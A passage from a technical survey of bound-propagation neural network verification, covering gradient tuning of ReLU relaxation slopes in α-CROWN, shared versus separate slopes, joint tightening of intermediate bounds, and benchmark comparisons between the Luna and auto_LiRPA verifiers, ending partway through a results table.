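The best slopes, α₁ = 1/2 and α₂ = 1, give the exact answer, 1/2. The slopes α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 give a bound of 0. Halfway between these two settings, at α₁ = 3/4 and α₂ = 1/2, the bound is also 0. This is below 1/4, the average of the bounds at the two settings, so g is not concave.

Gradient ascent also gets stuck at α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0. Raising α₂ slightly makes the bound negative, because with α₁ = 1 the relaxed input to the outer neuron is −0.5 at x = −2. The true input there is 1.5, but the inner neuron's lower line is too loose. Raising α₂ would improve the bound only if α₁ were first lowered below 3/4, but the gradient with respect to α₁ is zero while α₂ = 0, because the inner neuron's coefficient is then zero.

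The starting slopes determine whether the ascent falls into this trap. CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives a bound of −0.5. With η = 0.1, the first step raises the bound to about −0.1 and the second to 0.26, approaching 1/2. If α₂ starts at 0.1 instead, it falls to 0 in three steps, while α₁ is still about 0.97. No small change in the slopes then raises the bound above 0.

This agrees with the earlier proof by Lyu and colleagues that tuning the lines is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers. When the verifier recomputes l and u in every round, they also depend on the slopes, which complicates the function further. LeCates and Wu saw some effects of this on aircraft collision avoidance networks. On properties with small bounds, the loss was nearly flat close to the optimum, and two implementations of α-CROWN converged to different local optima.

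A poor local optimum makes the certified bound looser, but the bound is still sound. In the example, the trapped ascent correctly certifies f(x) ≥ 0 but fails to certify f(x) ≥ 0.3, which is also true, so the verifier would have to return "unknown" for that property.

The starting point may matter more for activation functions other than the ReLU, because good initial lines are harder to find. Kern and colleagues use 100 steps of gradient descent to choose the initial slopes. In one of their examples with tanh, an S-shaped curve, α-CROWN's initial lines enclose an area of 7.48, compared with 4.54 for theirs. They verified more tanh properties than α-CROWN both before and after tuning, although the two methods also choose from different families of lines.

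### Stopping early and rounding

Since every setting of the slopes within [0, 1] gives a valid bound, each iteration proves a lower bound, and the verifier can stop after any of them. Wang and colleagues point out that soundness therefore requires neither convergence nor concavity. Many other numerical methods don't offer such a guarantee when stopped early. For example, an ordinary minimizer run on f may stop at a value well above the true minimum, and that value proves nothing about the inputs the run didn't visit.

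When the answer is only yes or no, a verifier can stop as soon as the bound crosses the threshold. When Le and colleagues certify that a decoder's error stays below a limit, they stop α-CROWN at the first pass that brings the upper bound on the error below that limit. In an easy case, this takes no more work than a fixed-slope method.

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. LeCates and Wu note that Luna, like other leading verifiers, stores and computes its bounds as floating-point numbers, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error. In the two-neuron network, the second step gave a bound of exactly 0, but floating-point arithmetic may give a value slightly above or below 0, and the verdict would then depend on the rounding. Stopping at the first nonnegative bound probably makes bounds this close to 0 more common, since further steps might have raised the bound. A verifier can guard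 against rounding error by rounding every operation in the direction that keeps the bound valid, or by requiring a margin larger than any error that could have accumulated.

Even perfect arithmetic inside the verifier would not cover the deployed network's own rounding, which is the weakness that Szász and colleagues exploited.

### Measured gains without splitting

There is little direct evidence of how much tuned slopes improve on fixed ones in whole networks when the verifier does not also split the problem. Most experiments with α-CROWN run it inside branch and bound, so their results combine the effects of tuning and splitting. For instance, Wang and colleagues' accuracy tables compare fixed-slope CROWN with a method that both tunes and splits.

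Xu and colleagues plot a single run of 200 steps. The certified bound starts well below the LP bound computed with CROWN's pre-activation bounds and soon rises above it. It could exceed that LP bound only because the run also tightened the pre-activation bounds. With those fixed, the best slopes can at most match it. The plot shows that tuning can improve the bound a lot, but one example doesn't show how often it does.

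Le and colleagues made a direct comparison in their work on image transmission by radio and found no gain. They tested a decoder from an image-transmission network with 143,400 parameters, trained to be less sensitive to noise. Its activation function was the PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned number a instead of setting them to zero as the ReLU does. α-CROWN still tunes the lower slope, which can now range from a to 1. The allowed inputs covered radio noise and a phase error of up to 10 degrees. They tested 700 cases, combining ten images, five noise levels, seven limits on the average pixel error, and two ways of describing the phase error to the verifier.

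DeepPoly, which uses fixed slopes, certified 211 of the 700 cases in about 0.10 seconds per query. α-CROWN certified the same 211 in about 0.11 seconds, all on its first pass, which is equivalent to DeepPoly. Tuning the slopes did not certify any of the other 489. Le and colleagues conclude that DeepPoly is the better default for this task.

That result is weaker evidence against tuning than it looks. The count of certified cases changes only when a bound crosses a limit. The limits were 0.025 apart, so tuning could have tightened many bounds without changing the count. The article also doesn't report how many steps α-CROWN was allowed, and a short run would have been less likely to help. But the fixed slopes were just as good for someone who needs only a yes or no at these limits.

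*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* reports what α-CROWN achieves by itself when the allowed set is a round ball. It has no results for fixed slopes, but its figures limit how large the gain from tuning could have been. On CNN-A, a classifier of small colour photos, with a radius of 24/255, α-CROWN certified 7.5% of the images and took 2.2 seconds on average. Attacks showed that no verifier could have certified more than 55.5%. If the ascent started from CROWN's slopes and kept its best bound, CROWN cannot have certified more than 7.5%, so tuning added at most 7.5 percentage points. Across the fourteen networks in the comparison, the highest share α-CROWN certified was 24.5%. On four of them it certified nothing, so by this measure the gain there was zero.

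Lyu and colleagues found more favourable results with FROWN, which gained 11 to 25% over CROWN on small ReLU networks. They measured the largest certified ε, which can reflect small improvements that a count of certified images at one fixed radius would miss.

Whether a modest gain is worth the extra passes depends on how often the verifier must compute a bound. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow: Improving Worst-Case Guarantees during Training* (2025) trains networks to choose operating settings for an electricity grid. Training computes certified bounds repeatedly as the weights change, and running an ascent each time would put a second optimization loop inside the first. The paper therefore uses CROWN's fixed slopes during training and uses tuned slopes, together with branch and bound, only to certify the finished network.

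## Separate slopes for each output and each hidden neuron being bounded

A verifier usually has to compute many bounds in one run. To certify a photo against nine rival classes, it needs nine certified bounds, one for each difference between the correct class's score and a rival's. Each difference is one row of the output specification. The verifier also needs a lower and an upper bound on the input to every ReLU in the later hidden layers. The backward passes for all these bounds go through the same early neurons. The verifier can use one slope per neuron in every pass, or it can keep a separate copy of the slopes for each bound and tune it for that bound alone.

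### Why the copies may differ

With separate copies of the slope, one pass may replace ReLU(x) with 0 while another replaces it with x. Both replacements are valid because each pass uses its line only as a lower bound, and ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x both hold for every x.

Each backward pass is a complete proof of its own bound. Later passes use only the bounds l and u for each neuron from earlier ones, and these are valid no matter which slopes produced them. A verifier can therefore bound the same target twice with different slopes and keep the tighter result. The Python library auto_LiRPA, which computes the bounds for the verifier α,β-CROWN, can combine bounds this way. According to its *API Usage* page, a user can supply reference bounds for the hidden layers, and the library compares them with its own and uses the tighter ones.

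### What a shared slope costs

Suppose a network has both outputs from the earlier one-neuron example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − x, with x from −2 to 2. Both have a true minimum of 0, and their certified lower bounds are −2α and −2(1 − α). If the outputs share α, the bounds always add up to −2, so the worse one is at most −1. With separate slopes, the first output can use α = 0 and the second α = 1, which makes both bounds 0.

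Gradient ascent on the sum of the two bounds would not even find the best compromise, because the sum is always −2 and its gradient is zero. The slope stays where it started, so from CROWN's slope of 1, the bounds remain at −2 and 0. In general, a summed loss favours the output whose bound responds most strongly to the shared slope. If the first output were 3·ReLU(x), the sum would be −6α − 2(1 − α) = −2 − 4α, and the ascent would push α down to 0, making the first bound exact and leaving the second at −2.

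A hidden neuron and an output can also need different slopes. Let h = ReLU(x), again with x from −2 to 2, and let

z = h − x + 1/2

f(x) = 2h − ReLU(z) − x + 1.

The value z never falls below 1/2, so the second ReLU is always on and f simplifies to h + 1/2, which has a minimum of 1/2. To prove that z is positive, the verifier has to bound h − x from below, and the best slope for this is 1. After proving that the second ReLU is always on, it has to bound h + 1/2 from below, and the best slope for that is 0. Using 1 in the pass for z and 0 in the pass for f gives the exact minimum.

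If both passes must use the same slope, the results are much worse:

| Shared slope α | Lower limit on z | Certified bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The upper limit on z is 2.5 in every row of the table because it doesn't depend on α. The best shared slope, about 0.23, gives a bound of about −0.09. A verifier with shared slopes therefore cannot prove f(x) ≥ 0 without splitting, although separate slopes prove f(x) ≥ 1/2.

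The first version of α-CROWN was limited by using the same slopes for both the pre-activation bounds and the output bound. Xu and colleagues label each slope only by its layer and its position in that layer. The earlier FROWN method avoided this limitation by using a separate set of lines to bound each hidden neuron.

### When sharing costs nothing

Write gₖ(α) for the certified bound on target k, with the pre-activation bounds fixed. Then

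max over α of Σₖ gₖ(α) ≤ Σₖ ( max over αₖ of gₖ(αₖ) ).

The left side is the best total with shared slopes, and the right side is the best total with separate ones. They are equal exactly when a single setting of the slopes is best for every target.

This is always the case when there is only one target. In the benchmark that Xu and colleagues used, each property compares the correct class with one wrong class chosen in advance, so the specification has a single row. Like Wang and colleagues, they define the network as having one output, so neither paper's formulas need an index for outputs. But the example with z and f also has only one output, and sharing still loosened its bound. With a single row, sharing is harmless only if the pre-activation bounds don't depend on the slopes tuned in the output pass.

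Several targets can also share a slope without loss if the slope appears in only one of their bounds. For example, the outputs ReLU(x) and −ReLU(x) can share one because the lower bound on −ReLU(x) uses the upper line, which does not depend on that slope.

Sharing a slope can also loosen the bounds without changing the verification result. Suppose the verifier has to prove that ReLU(x) + 1.2 and ReLU(x) − x + 1.2 are both nonnegative on [−2, 2]. The first proof needs a slope of at most 0.6 and the second a slope of at least 0.4, so a shared slope of 0.5 proves both. Ascent on the sum of the bounds would fail from CROWN's starting slope of 1 because the gradient is again zero. Ascent on the smaller bound would succeed. At α = 1 the bounds are −0.8 and 1.2, so ascent increases the first, and two steps with a step size of 0.1 lower the slope to 0.6, where the bounds are 0 and 0.4.

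### The full index of a slope

If no slopes are shared, each slope is indexed by the neuron whose ReLU it bounds, the target of the backward pass, the direction of the bound (lower or upper), and the sub-domain.

Using separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds makes no difference in a network with one hidden layer, because a neuron's coefficient is the same weight in both bounds. Its slope appears in the lower bound if the weight is positive and in the upper bound if it is negative. In a deeper network, the slope can appear in both. In the earlier target ReLU(A) − ReLU(B), suppose a neuron's output h goes with weight 1 into both A and B, both upper lines have slope 1/2, and both lower lines have slope 1. The coefficient on h is then 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the target's lower bound and 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 in its upper bound, so both bounds use the lower line for h.

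The best value of that slope may differ between the lower and upper bounds. The linear lower function may reach its minimum at a different input from the one where the linear upper function reaches its maximum. Each bound improves with a higher slope if the value entering the neuron at that bound's input is positive, and with a lower slope if the value is negative. When the two values have opposite signs, raising the slope improves one bound and worsens the other. LeCates and Wu therefore run the ascent twice in Luna, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds, with a different set of slopes each time. The second run takes more computing time. Verifying a property of the form f(x) ≥ 0 requires only a lower bound on the output, although the hidden neurons still need both lower and upper bounds.

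Sub-domains need their own slopes because splitting a neuron changes the function that the backward pass has to bound. In the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1.8, the best slope for z₁ on the whole box was 0.5, with a bound of 0.3. After a split on z₂, the backward pass gives

α₁ − 0.2 if z₂ ≥ 0, and

1.8 − α₁ if z₂ < 0.

If both sub-domains keep the old slope of 0.5, their bounds are 0.3 and 1.3. The bound for the whole box is the smaller of the two, so the split leaves it at 0.3. Optimizing the slope separately in each sub-domain raises α₁ to 1 in the first and lowers it to 0 in the second. The bounds become 0.8 and 1.8, so the bound for the whole box rises to 0.8, the true minimum of f.

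To limit computation, Xu and colleagues bounded 400 sub-domains at a time on their smallest network and took ten gradient steps per batch, compared with 100 for the undivided problem. The library auto_LiRPA can bound up to hundreds of thousands of sub-domains in one pass, but the number of slopes grows with each additional label. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies these slopes as the main memory bottleneck during branch and bound.

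### Tuning every output in one ascent

Separate slopes don't require a separate program run for each output. Suppose the pre-activation bounds are fixed and output k has its own slopes αₖ. The total to maximize is

g₁(α₁) + g₂(α₂) + … + gₘ(αₘ).

The derivative with respect to any slope in α₁ involves only g₁, because the other terms don't contain that slope. Plain gradient ascent on the total therefore makes the same updates as m separate ascents. The same argument applies to sub-domains, so a verifier can add up the bounds of a whole batch. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* page describes the default loss as this sum over all sub-domains and specification rows. The library's default optimizer, Adam, also keeps the problems independent, because it adapts the step for each parameter using only that parameter's past gradients.

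With separate slopes, switching the loss from the sum of the bounds to the smallest bound would not change the best achievable bounds. It would usually slow the search, though, because only the slopes for the output with the smallest bound would have a nonzero gradient at each step.

The stopping rule can still make the problems affect one another. If the verifier stops when the total seems to have levelled off, an output that was still improving is not optimized further. Keeping only the iteration with the best total can also discard a better bound that one output reached earlier, unless the verifier records the best bound for each output separately. In auto_LiRPA, a user can set a threshold so that the ascent continues only for sub-domains whose bounds have not passed it.

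The total no longer separates in this way when the verifier also tunes the pre-activation bounds. Let γ stand for the slopes used to compute those bounds. Output k has the bound gₖ(αₖ, γ), and since γ appears in every term, its gradient is the sum of the gradients from all the outputs. For any fixed γ, each αₖ can still be optimized separately, but an update to γ that tightens one output's bound may loosen another's.

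If each hidden neuron has separate slopes for its lower and upper bounds, this conflict should disappear at the optimum. Narrower pre-activation bounds shrink the triangle around a ReLU, so they can only raise the LP bound. The best output slopes can match the LP bound computed from the same pre-activation bounds, as Xu and colleagues point out. The narrowest pre-activation bounds are therefore best for every output, provided each output then tunes its own slopes. Before the ascent reaches that optimum, the outputs' gradients with respect to γ may still point in different directions.

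When hidden neurons share slopes, sometimes no choice of slopes resolves the conflict. Take z = h − x + 1/2 from the earlier example and add a second hidden neuron whose input is v = h + 1/2. Both z and v are always at least 1/2. With one shared slope γ for h, their lower limits are 2γ − 3/2 for z and 1/2 − 2γ for v. These always add up to −1, so at least one is negative and that neuron must count as unstable. The best slope is γ = 1 for an output that depends only on z, and γ = 0 for one that depends only on v.

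### How auto_LiRPA and Luna store the slopes

By default, auto_LiRPA does not make the neurons in a hidden layer share slopes. The `use_shared_alpha` option makes them all use the same set when the verifier bounds them. The documentation recommends this option for very large models because it saves memory, though the bounds are slightly looser. It describes the option only for hidden neurons and does not specify how the rows of the output specification are indexed. Another option, `fix_intermediate_layer_bounds`, is on by default and restricts the tuning to the last layer's bounds, so a user has to turn it off to tune the slopes used to compute the pre-activation bounds.

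α,β-CROWN has a similar switch. MathWorks, the company that makes the numerical software MATLAB, documents it for MATLAB's interface to the verifier, where sharing is also off by default. One of the verifier's own configuration files turns it on. MathWorks reproduces these settings, which are for the ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance networks. But the same file selects plain CROWN as the bounding method, so the switch may have little or no effect there.

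Luna stores its slopes in a map keyed by both the node where the slopes apply, usually a layer of ReLUs, and the node where the backward pass began. A pass that started at the third layer therefore uses different slopes at the first layer than a pass that started at the output. At each step of the ascent, Luna collects the slopes from all these passes into one list and updates them together.

Luna creates a slope for a neuron only when a backward pass first reaches it, and only if the neuron is unstable according to interval bounds. Interval bounds are often loose, so Luna may create slopes for neurons that a later backward pass proves stable.

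A single pass in Luna can bound a whole layer of neurons, with one row of coefficients for each neuron. The second key distinguishes passes by their starting node, so the slopes for a hidden layer are separate from those for the output. LeCates and Wu don't specify whether the rows within a pass also have separate slopes. If the rows don't, z and v in the last example would still have to share a slope, since they belong to the same layer.

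### Evidence from real networks

No published experiment seems to compare shared and separate slopes while keeping everything else the same. LeCates and Wu write that bounds are often less precise when the lower and upper runs share slopes, but they give no figures. The auto_LiRPA documentation gives no measurement for "slightly" either. The loss of precision is large in the small examples above, but they were built so that the targets would need opposite slopes.

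The closest thing to a measurement is LeCates and Wu's comparison of Luna with auto_LiRPA on eleven benchmark sets, using the same number of steps and learning rate for both. On CPUs, Luna's output ranges were narrower on average in five sets, equal in four and very slightly wider in two. The largest relative difference was on networks that approximate controllers, where Luna's average width was 43.44, about 10% narrower than auto_LiRPA's 48.53.

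LeCates and Wu attribute the improvement to the two-key map and two other design choices. But they ran auto_LiRPA with its default settings, which keep pre-activation bounds fixed, according to its documentation. Luna's advantage may therefore come simply from tuning the pre-activation bounds rather than from giving each pass its own slopes.

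## Tightening intermediate bounds together with the output bound

If gradient ascent tunes only the slopes in the output's backward pass, the intermediate bounds l and u stay fixed. But l and u come from their own backward passes, which also contain lower slopes. Joint optimization tunes the slopes in all of these passes together, so the relaxation improves from one step to the next.

### How the gradient reaches the early slopes

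The slopes in a hidden neuron's backward passes determine its bounds l and u. These bounds set the neuron's upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), which the output pass uses wherever the neuron has a negative coefficient. A small change in an early slope therefore changes the output bound, and the chain rule gives the derivative.

Suppose an unstable neuron has the accumulated coefficient A < 0 in the output pass, and let ẑ again be the value that reaches it when the minimizing input passes through the network of lines. Differentiating the upper line gives

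∂g/∂l = |A|·u(u − ẑ)/(u − l)²

∂g/∂u = −|A|·|l|(ẑ − l)/(u − l)².

If ẑ lies between l and u, the output bound's derivative is positive or zero with respect to l and negative or zero with respect to u, so the bound improves when l rises or u falls. Multiplying these derivatives by those of l or u with respect to an early slope gives that slope's gradient.

Neurons with a positive coefficient pass no gradient to l and u, because their lower line αz contains neither. This does not weaken the output bound. If l were tightened enough to prove that the neuron is always on, its ReLU would equal z, which the line already gives at α = 1. If u were tightened enough to prove that it is always off, the ReLU would equal 0, which the line gives at α = 0.

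Automatic differentiation computes these gradients along with the others. Xu and colleagues explain that a linear program cannot tune l and u in the same way, because if they were variables, the constraint for the upper line would multiply and divide unknowns and no longer be linear.

### A network with two layers

Let x range from −2 to 2, and let

z = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 1/4

f(x) = z − ReLU(z).

Since ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, z never falls below 1/4. The second ReLU is always on, and f is 0 for every x.

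Call the slope in the pass for z's lower limit γ, and the slope in the output pass α. Both belong to the same neuron, ReLU(x). The pass for z gives

l = 1/4 − 2|γ − 1/2|.

CROWN's rule sets γ to 1, so l = −0.75. The upper limit, u = 1.25, uses the upper line for ReLU(x) and does not depend on γ. CROWN therefore puts z between −0.75 and 1.25 and has to relax the second ReLU. Its upper line is 0.625z + 0.46875, so

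f(x) ≥ 0.375z − 0.46875 ≥ 0.375(αx − x/2 + 1/4) − 0.46875.

With CROWN's slope α = 1, the certified bound is −0.75. The best output slope is 1/2, which cancels x and gives −0.375. A linear program with the same l and u does no better, because its constraints allow x = 0 with the first ReLU set to 0 and the second to 0.625, which gives z = 0.25 and f = −0.375.

Changing γ instead of α makes the certified bound exact. With γ = 1/2, the lower limit l becomes 0.25, so the second neuron is stable and f(x) = z − z = 0.

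To see how the output's gradient finds this change, keep α at 1/2 and let l vary. As long as l is negative, the certified bound is

l/(1.25 − l).

This equals −0.375 at l = −0.75 and rises to 0 as l rises to 0. Its derivative with respect to l is 1.25/(1.25 − l)², which is 0.3125 at l = −0.75 and agrees with the general formula. Since l rises by 2 for each unit that γ falls, the gradient with respect to γ is −0.625. Gradient ascent therefore lowers γ, even though γ does not appear in the output pass.

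Starting both slopes at CROWN's value of 1 and taking steps of size 0.1 gives:

| Steps taken | Output slope α | Slope γ behind l | l | Certified bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.875 | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.724 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.841 | 0.517 | 0.22 | 0 |

After three steps, α is still far from 1/2, but this no longer matters because z cancels. The ascent did not have to reach γ = 1/2 exactly, since any γ from 0.375 to 0.625 makes l nonnegative, and the bound is then exactly 0. Tuning α alone could never have raised the bound above −0.375.

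### Is the result tighter than a linear program?

Xu and colleagues state that their optimized bounds can be tighter than LP bounds. This is true in the example, where the optimized bound is 0 and the LP bound is −0.375. The LP bound is looser because the linear program used CROWN's lower bound of −0.75 for z. With the optimized lower bound of 0.25 for z, the linear program also gives 0.

For any fixed intermediate bounds l and u, the best output slopes give exactly the LP bound. This follows from the connection Salman and colleagues made between the slopes and the dual variables of the linear program, and Wang and colleagues state it as a corollary. Joint tuning can therefore beat a linear program only if that program uses looser intermediate bounds.

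According to Xu and colleagues, most linear programs in verifiers of the time took their intermediate bounds from untuned linear bounds or from weaker methods such as interval arithmetic. On a poster about the same work, they word the claim more carefully and compare their bounds with those of "regular LP verifiers".

Xu and colleagues plot a 200-step run in which the ascent's bound soon becomes tighter than the LP bound computed with CROWN's intermediate bounds. They also plot a second LP bound, computed with the intermediate bounds that the ascent found, which is slightly tighter than the tuned bound. The output slopes were therefore still not quite optimal after 200 steps, since the best slopes would have matched the second LP bound.

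An appendix by Wang and colleagues extends the comparison to seven networks and, unlike their main accuracy tables, includes a method that tunes slopes jointly without splitting any neurons. Its table gives the percentage of 200 images that each method certified for each network. Each pixel may change by up to 0.3 for the first network, which classifies handwritten digits, and by up to 2/255 for the other six, which classify small colour photos.

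| Network | CROWN | LP, Wong and Kolter's intermediate bounds | LP, CROWN's intermediate bounds | Joint tuning | LP, jointly tuned intermediate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, digits | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 14.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv, photos | 35.5 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
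| CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

On three of the seven networks, joint tuning certified more images than the linear program with CROWN's intermediate bounds, and on the other four it certified the same number. The difference was large on the digit network but only one or two images out of 200 on two of the photo networks. The rebuilt linear program never certified more images than joint tuning, so the small gap in Xu and colleagues' plot did not affect the number of certified images here.

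Tuning the output slopes alone can do no better than the linear program with CROWN's intermediate bounds. On the digit network, such tuning could have raised the share from 1.0% to at most 3.5%, so the rest of the rise to 14.0% required better intermediate bounds. On CNN-B-Adv-4, better output slopes could account for the whole gain.

Although the linear program solves the last step exactly, with Wong and Kolter's looser intermediate bounds it certified fewer images than plain CROWN on six of the seven networks, and the same number on the seventh. On CNN-B-Adv it took an average of 612 seconds per image and certified 14.5%, while CROWN took half a second and certified 21.5%.

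### The limit on what joint tuning can achieve

A verifier can also compute the intermediate bounds with linear programs. It minimizes and maximizes the input to each hidden neuron, uses the results to build the triangles for the next layer, and finishes with a linear program for the output. Salman and colleagues call this procedure LP-ALL. In their LP-LAST procedure, the verifier solves only the final linear program and takes the intermediate bounds from a faster method.

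Joint tuning can give tighter bounds than LP-LAST, but not tighter than LP-ALL. Let [l, u] be the range that α-CROWN, with any slopes, finds for a neuron, and let [l\*, u\*] be the range that LP-ALL finds. In the first hidden layer, both ranges are exact. Suppose that, up to some layer, every [l\*, u\*] lies inside the corresponding [l, u].

Narrowing a neuron's range [l, u] gives a triangle that lies inside the original one. Both triangles are bounded below by 0 and z, and raising l or reducing u lowers the upper line between l and u. If the narrower range makes the neuron stable, the triangle shrinks to a segment of the ReLU's graph, which also lies inside the original triangle.

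For a neuron in the next layer, LP-ALL therefore minimizes over a smaller set than a linear program built from α-CROWN's ranges, so its minimum is at least as high. The minimum of that second program is in turn at least as high as α-CROWN's lower limit, because slopes can at most match a linear program with the same l and u. It follows that l ≤ l\*, and the same argument for the maximum gives u ≥ u\*. Repeating this step for each layer up to the output gives

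joint tuning ≤ LP with the jointly tuned intermediate bounds ≤ LP-ALL ≤ true minimum.

If each hidden neuron had separate slopes for its lower and upper limits, and the ascent reached the best value of every slope, the first three quantities would be equal. In practice, the ascent takes a limited number of steps and can end in a poor local optimum. Wang and colleagues also make the neurons of a layer share slopes to keep the problem small.

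Experiments by Salman and colleagues show roughly how much there is to gain. They compared LP-ALL with Wong and Kolter's method, which uses the fixed slope u/(u − l), on eleven combinations of digit network and perturbation size. LP-ALL reduced the share of test images without a certificate by between 1 and 10 percentage points. For a normally trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.02, the share fell from 35.1% to 26.4%. No method of tuning the slopes, joint or not, could have reduced it further.

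### What the same improvement costs

Joint tuning requires less computation than LP-ALL. Xu and colleagues' smallest network has 1,124 ReLUs after its first hidden layer, so LP-ALL may have to solve more than 2,000 linear programs for one image before it reaches the output. The programs for one layer can run in parallel, but only after those for the previous layer have finished. Salman and colleagues wrote a scheduler that distributed the work over 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time in total. When they searched for the largest ε that LP-ALL could certify, the amount of computation limited them to ten images from each dataset.

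In Wang and colleagues' tests on the seven networks, joint tuning took an average of 1.6 to 5.5 seconds per image. Solving only the output's linear program, with the jointly tuned intermediate bounds, took 40 to 1,451 seconds, or 15 to about 360 times as long. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since joint tuning ran on a graphics processor and the linear programs could not.

On four very small digit classifiers, with 100 or 200 neurons per layer, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time limit computing some of the intermediate bounds with mixed integer programming. This method represents each ReLU's on and off states exactly, so its bounds can be tighter than those of LP-ALL. They found that these bounds helped but note that the approach does not scale beyond such small networks.

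Joint tuning also takes more computation than tuning the output slopes alone, because each step repeats the backward passes for the hidden layers as well as the one for the output. Based on Zhang and colleagues' operation counts for a single bound computation, this multiplies the work by roughly the number of layers. The software must also keep these passes in memory to differentiate them.

When Wang and colleagues combined joint tuning with branch and bound, they found that repeating it for every sub-domain took too much computation. They tuned the intermediate bounds once, before the first split. After a split, they updated the intermediate bounds of only the split neuron. This makes the later bounds looser but lets the verifier examine more sub-domains in the same time.

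They also measured what this single round of joint tuning contributed, on three sets of 100 properties of photo classifiers:

| Network | Average time without joint tuning | Average time with joint tuning | Timeouts in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 139.8 s | 118.2 s | 3% |
| Wide | 91.0 s | 78.3 s | 2% |
| Deep | 5.2 s | 5.7 s | 0% |

A few timeouts dominate the average times on Base and Wide, which makes the gains there look modest. If each timeout counts as the full hour, the three on Base add 108 seconds to both of its averages. On that assumption, joint tuning cut the average time for the properties that the verifier settled from about 33 to 11 seconds on Base, and from about 19 to 6 seconds on Wide. On Deep, the average number of sub-domains fell from 100 to 41, yet the run took slightly longer. These properties were so easy that tuning the intermediate bounds took more time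 than it saved.

### What the ascent should maximize

The loss in LeCates and Wu's program Luna contains only the output bounds, so the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds l and u receive a gradient only through their effect on the output bounds.

The alternative is to add a term for the width of the intermediate bounds to the loss. Tightening any hidden neuron's bounds would then lower the loss, even if that neuron currently has no effect on the output bound. LeCates and Wu decided against this because the two terms can conflict. Someone would have to choose their relative weight, and a weight that works for one network may not suit another. They report no experiment comparing the two losses. Lyu and colleagues' FROWN instead tuned each hidden neuron's bounds directly.

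A loss that contains only the output bounds also allows an intermediate bound to get looser during the ascent. With poor output slopes, a wider range can give a better output bound. The proof that narrower ranges are always better does not cover this case, because it compares linear programs, which correspond to the best output slopes.

In the two-layer network, suppose l = −0.2 and the output slope is still at CROWN's value of 1. The certified bound on f is −0.276 with u = 1.25, and it improves to −0.265 with the looser but equally valid u = 1.5. At the best output slope, 1/2, the tighter u gives the better bound, −0.138 instead of −0.147.

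The reversal follows from the formula for ∂g/∂u. With an output slope of 1, the value that reaches the second neuron is ẑ = −0.75, which is below l. The output pass uses such a loose line for the first ReLU that it includes values of z the verifier has already ruled out. To the left of l, increasing u lowers the upper line instead of raising it, so the derivative changes sign. In this small network u does not depend on any slope, so the ascent could not loosen u, but in a larger network it could.

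Intermediate bounds can also get looser when neurons share slopes, or when a step is too long and moves a slope past its best value. LeCates and Wu warn that the loosening can spread, because a looser bound may make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a relaxation error to every pass that goes through it.

### Luna's clamp

Luna prevents this by remembering the best intermediate bounds found so far. It starts with those from the initial CROWN pass. If a later step computes a lower limit l for some neuron, Luna uses

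max(l_best, l),

and it treats upper limits in the same way with a minimum. This is sound because both numbers are valid lower limits. Whenever a step finds a tighter limit, that becomes the new l_best.

An ordinary maximum would block the gradient whenever l is below l_best, because a small change in l then has no effect on the maximum and the slopes that determine l get a gradient of zero. In the two-layer network, suppose the best value so far is l_best = −0.15, from γ = 0.7, and a long step then takes γ to 0.2, where l = −0.35. The maximum keeps the bound at −0.15, but γ gets zero gradient, so with plain gradient steps it would stay at 0.2 and the bound would never improve.

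LeCates and Wu avoid this in Luna with a straight-through estimator, which computes the bounds with max(l_best, l) but differentiates as if it had used l. In the example, with an output slope of 1/2, the gradient with respect to γ is then about 1.28. One step of size 0.1 moves γ to about 0.33, where l is −0.09. This is better than −0.15, so −0.09 becomes the new l_best.

Luna therefore does not follow the true gradient of the bound it computes. This can affect the search path, but the result is still valid. The clamp also prevents the temporary improvements that a looser intermediate bound can bring while the output slopes are poor. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because narrower bounds are better once the output slopes are well tuned.

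### Luna compared with auto_LiRPA

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on eleven benchmark sets from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Luna did not support the competition's other five regular sets. Both programs took 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.5. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds and 40 processor cores. In a second round of tests, each run also had one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

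The table shows the average width of the output ranges in the GPU tests, where both programs finished every instance. It also shows the average time per instance in both rounds. Each cell lists Luna's figure first and auto_LiRPA's second.

| Benchmark set | Width (GPU) | Seconds (CPU) | Seconds (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 863.74 / 879.27 | 1.41 / 6.19 | 3.94 / 13.06 |
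| Cersyve, control certificates | 4.27 / 4.38 | 1.23 / 6.77 | 3.79 / 13.08 |
| CIFAR-100, photos | 4.23 / 4.23 | 44.88 / 136.59 | 13.32 / 25.37 |
| Collins RUL, maintenance | 35.80 / 35.98 | 3.57 / 5.78 | 2.45 / 9.33 |
| CORA, images | 12073.44 / 12067.99 | 8.37 / 9.53 | 5.25 / 11.93 |
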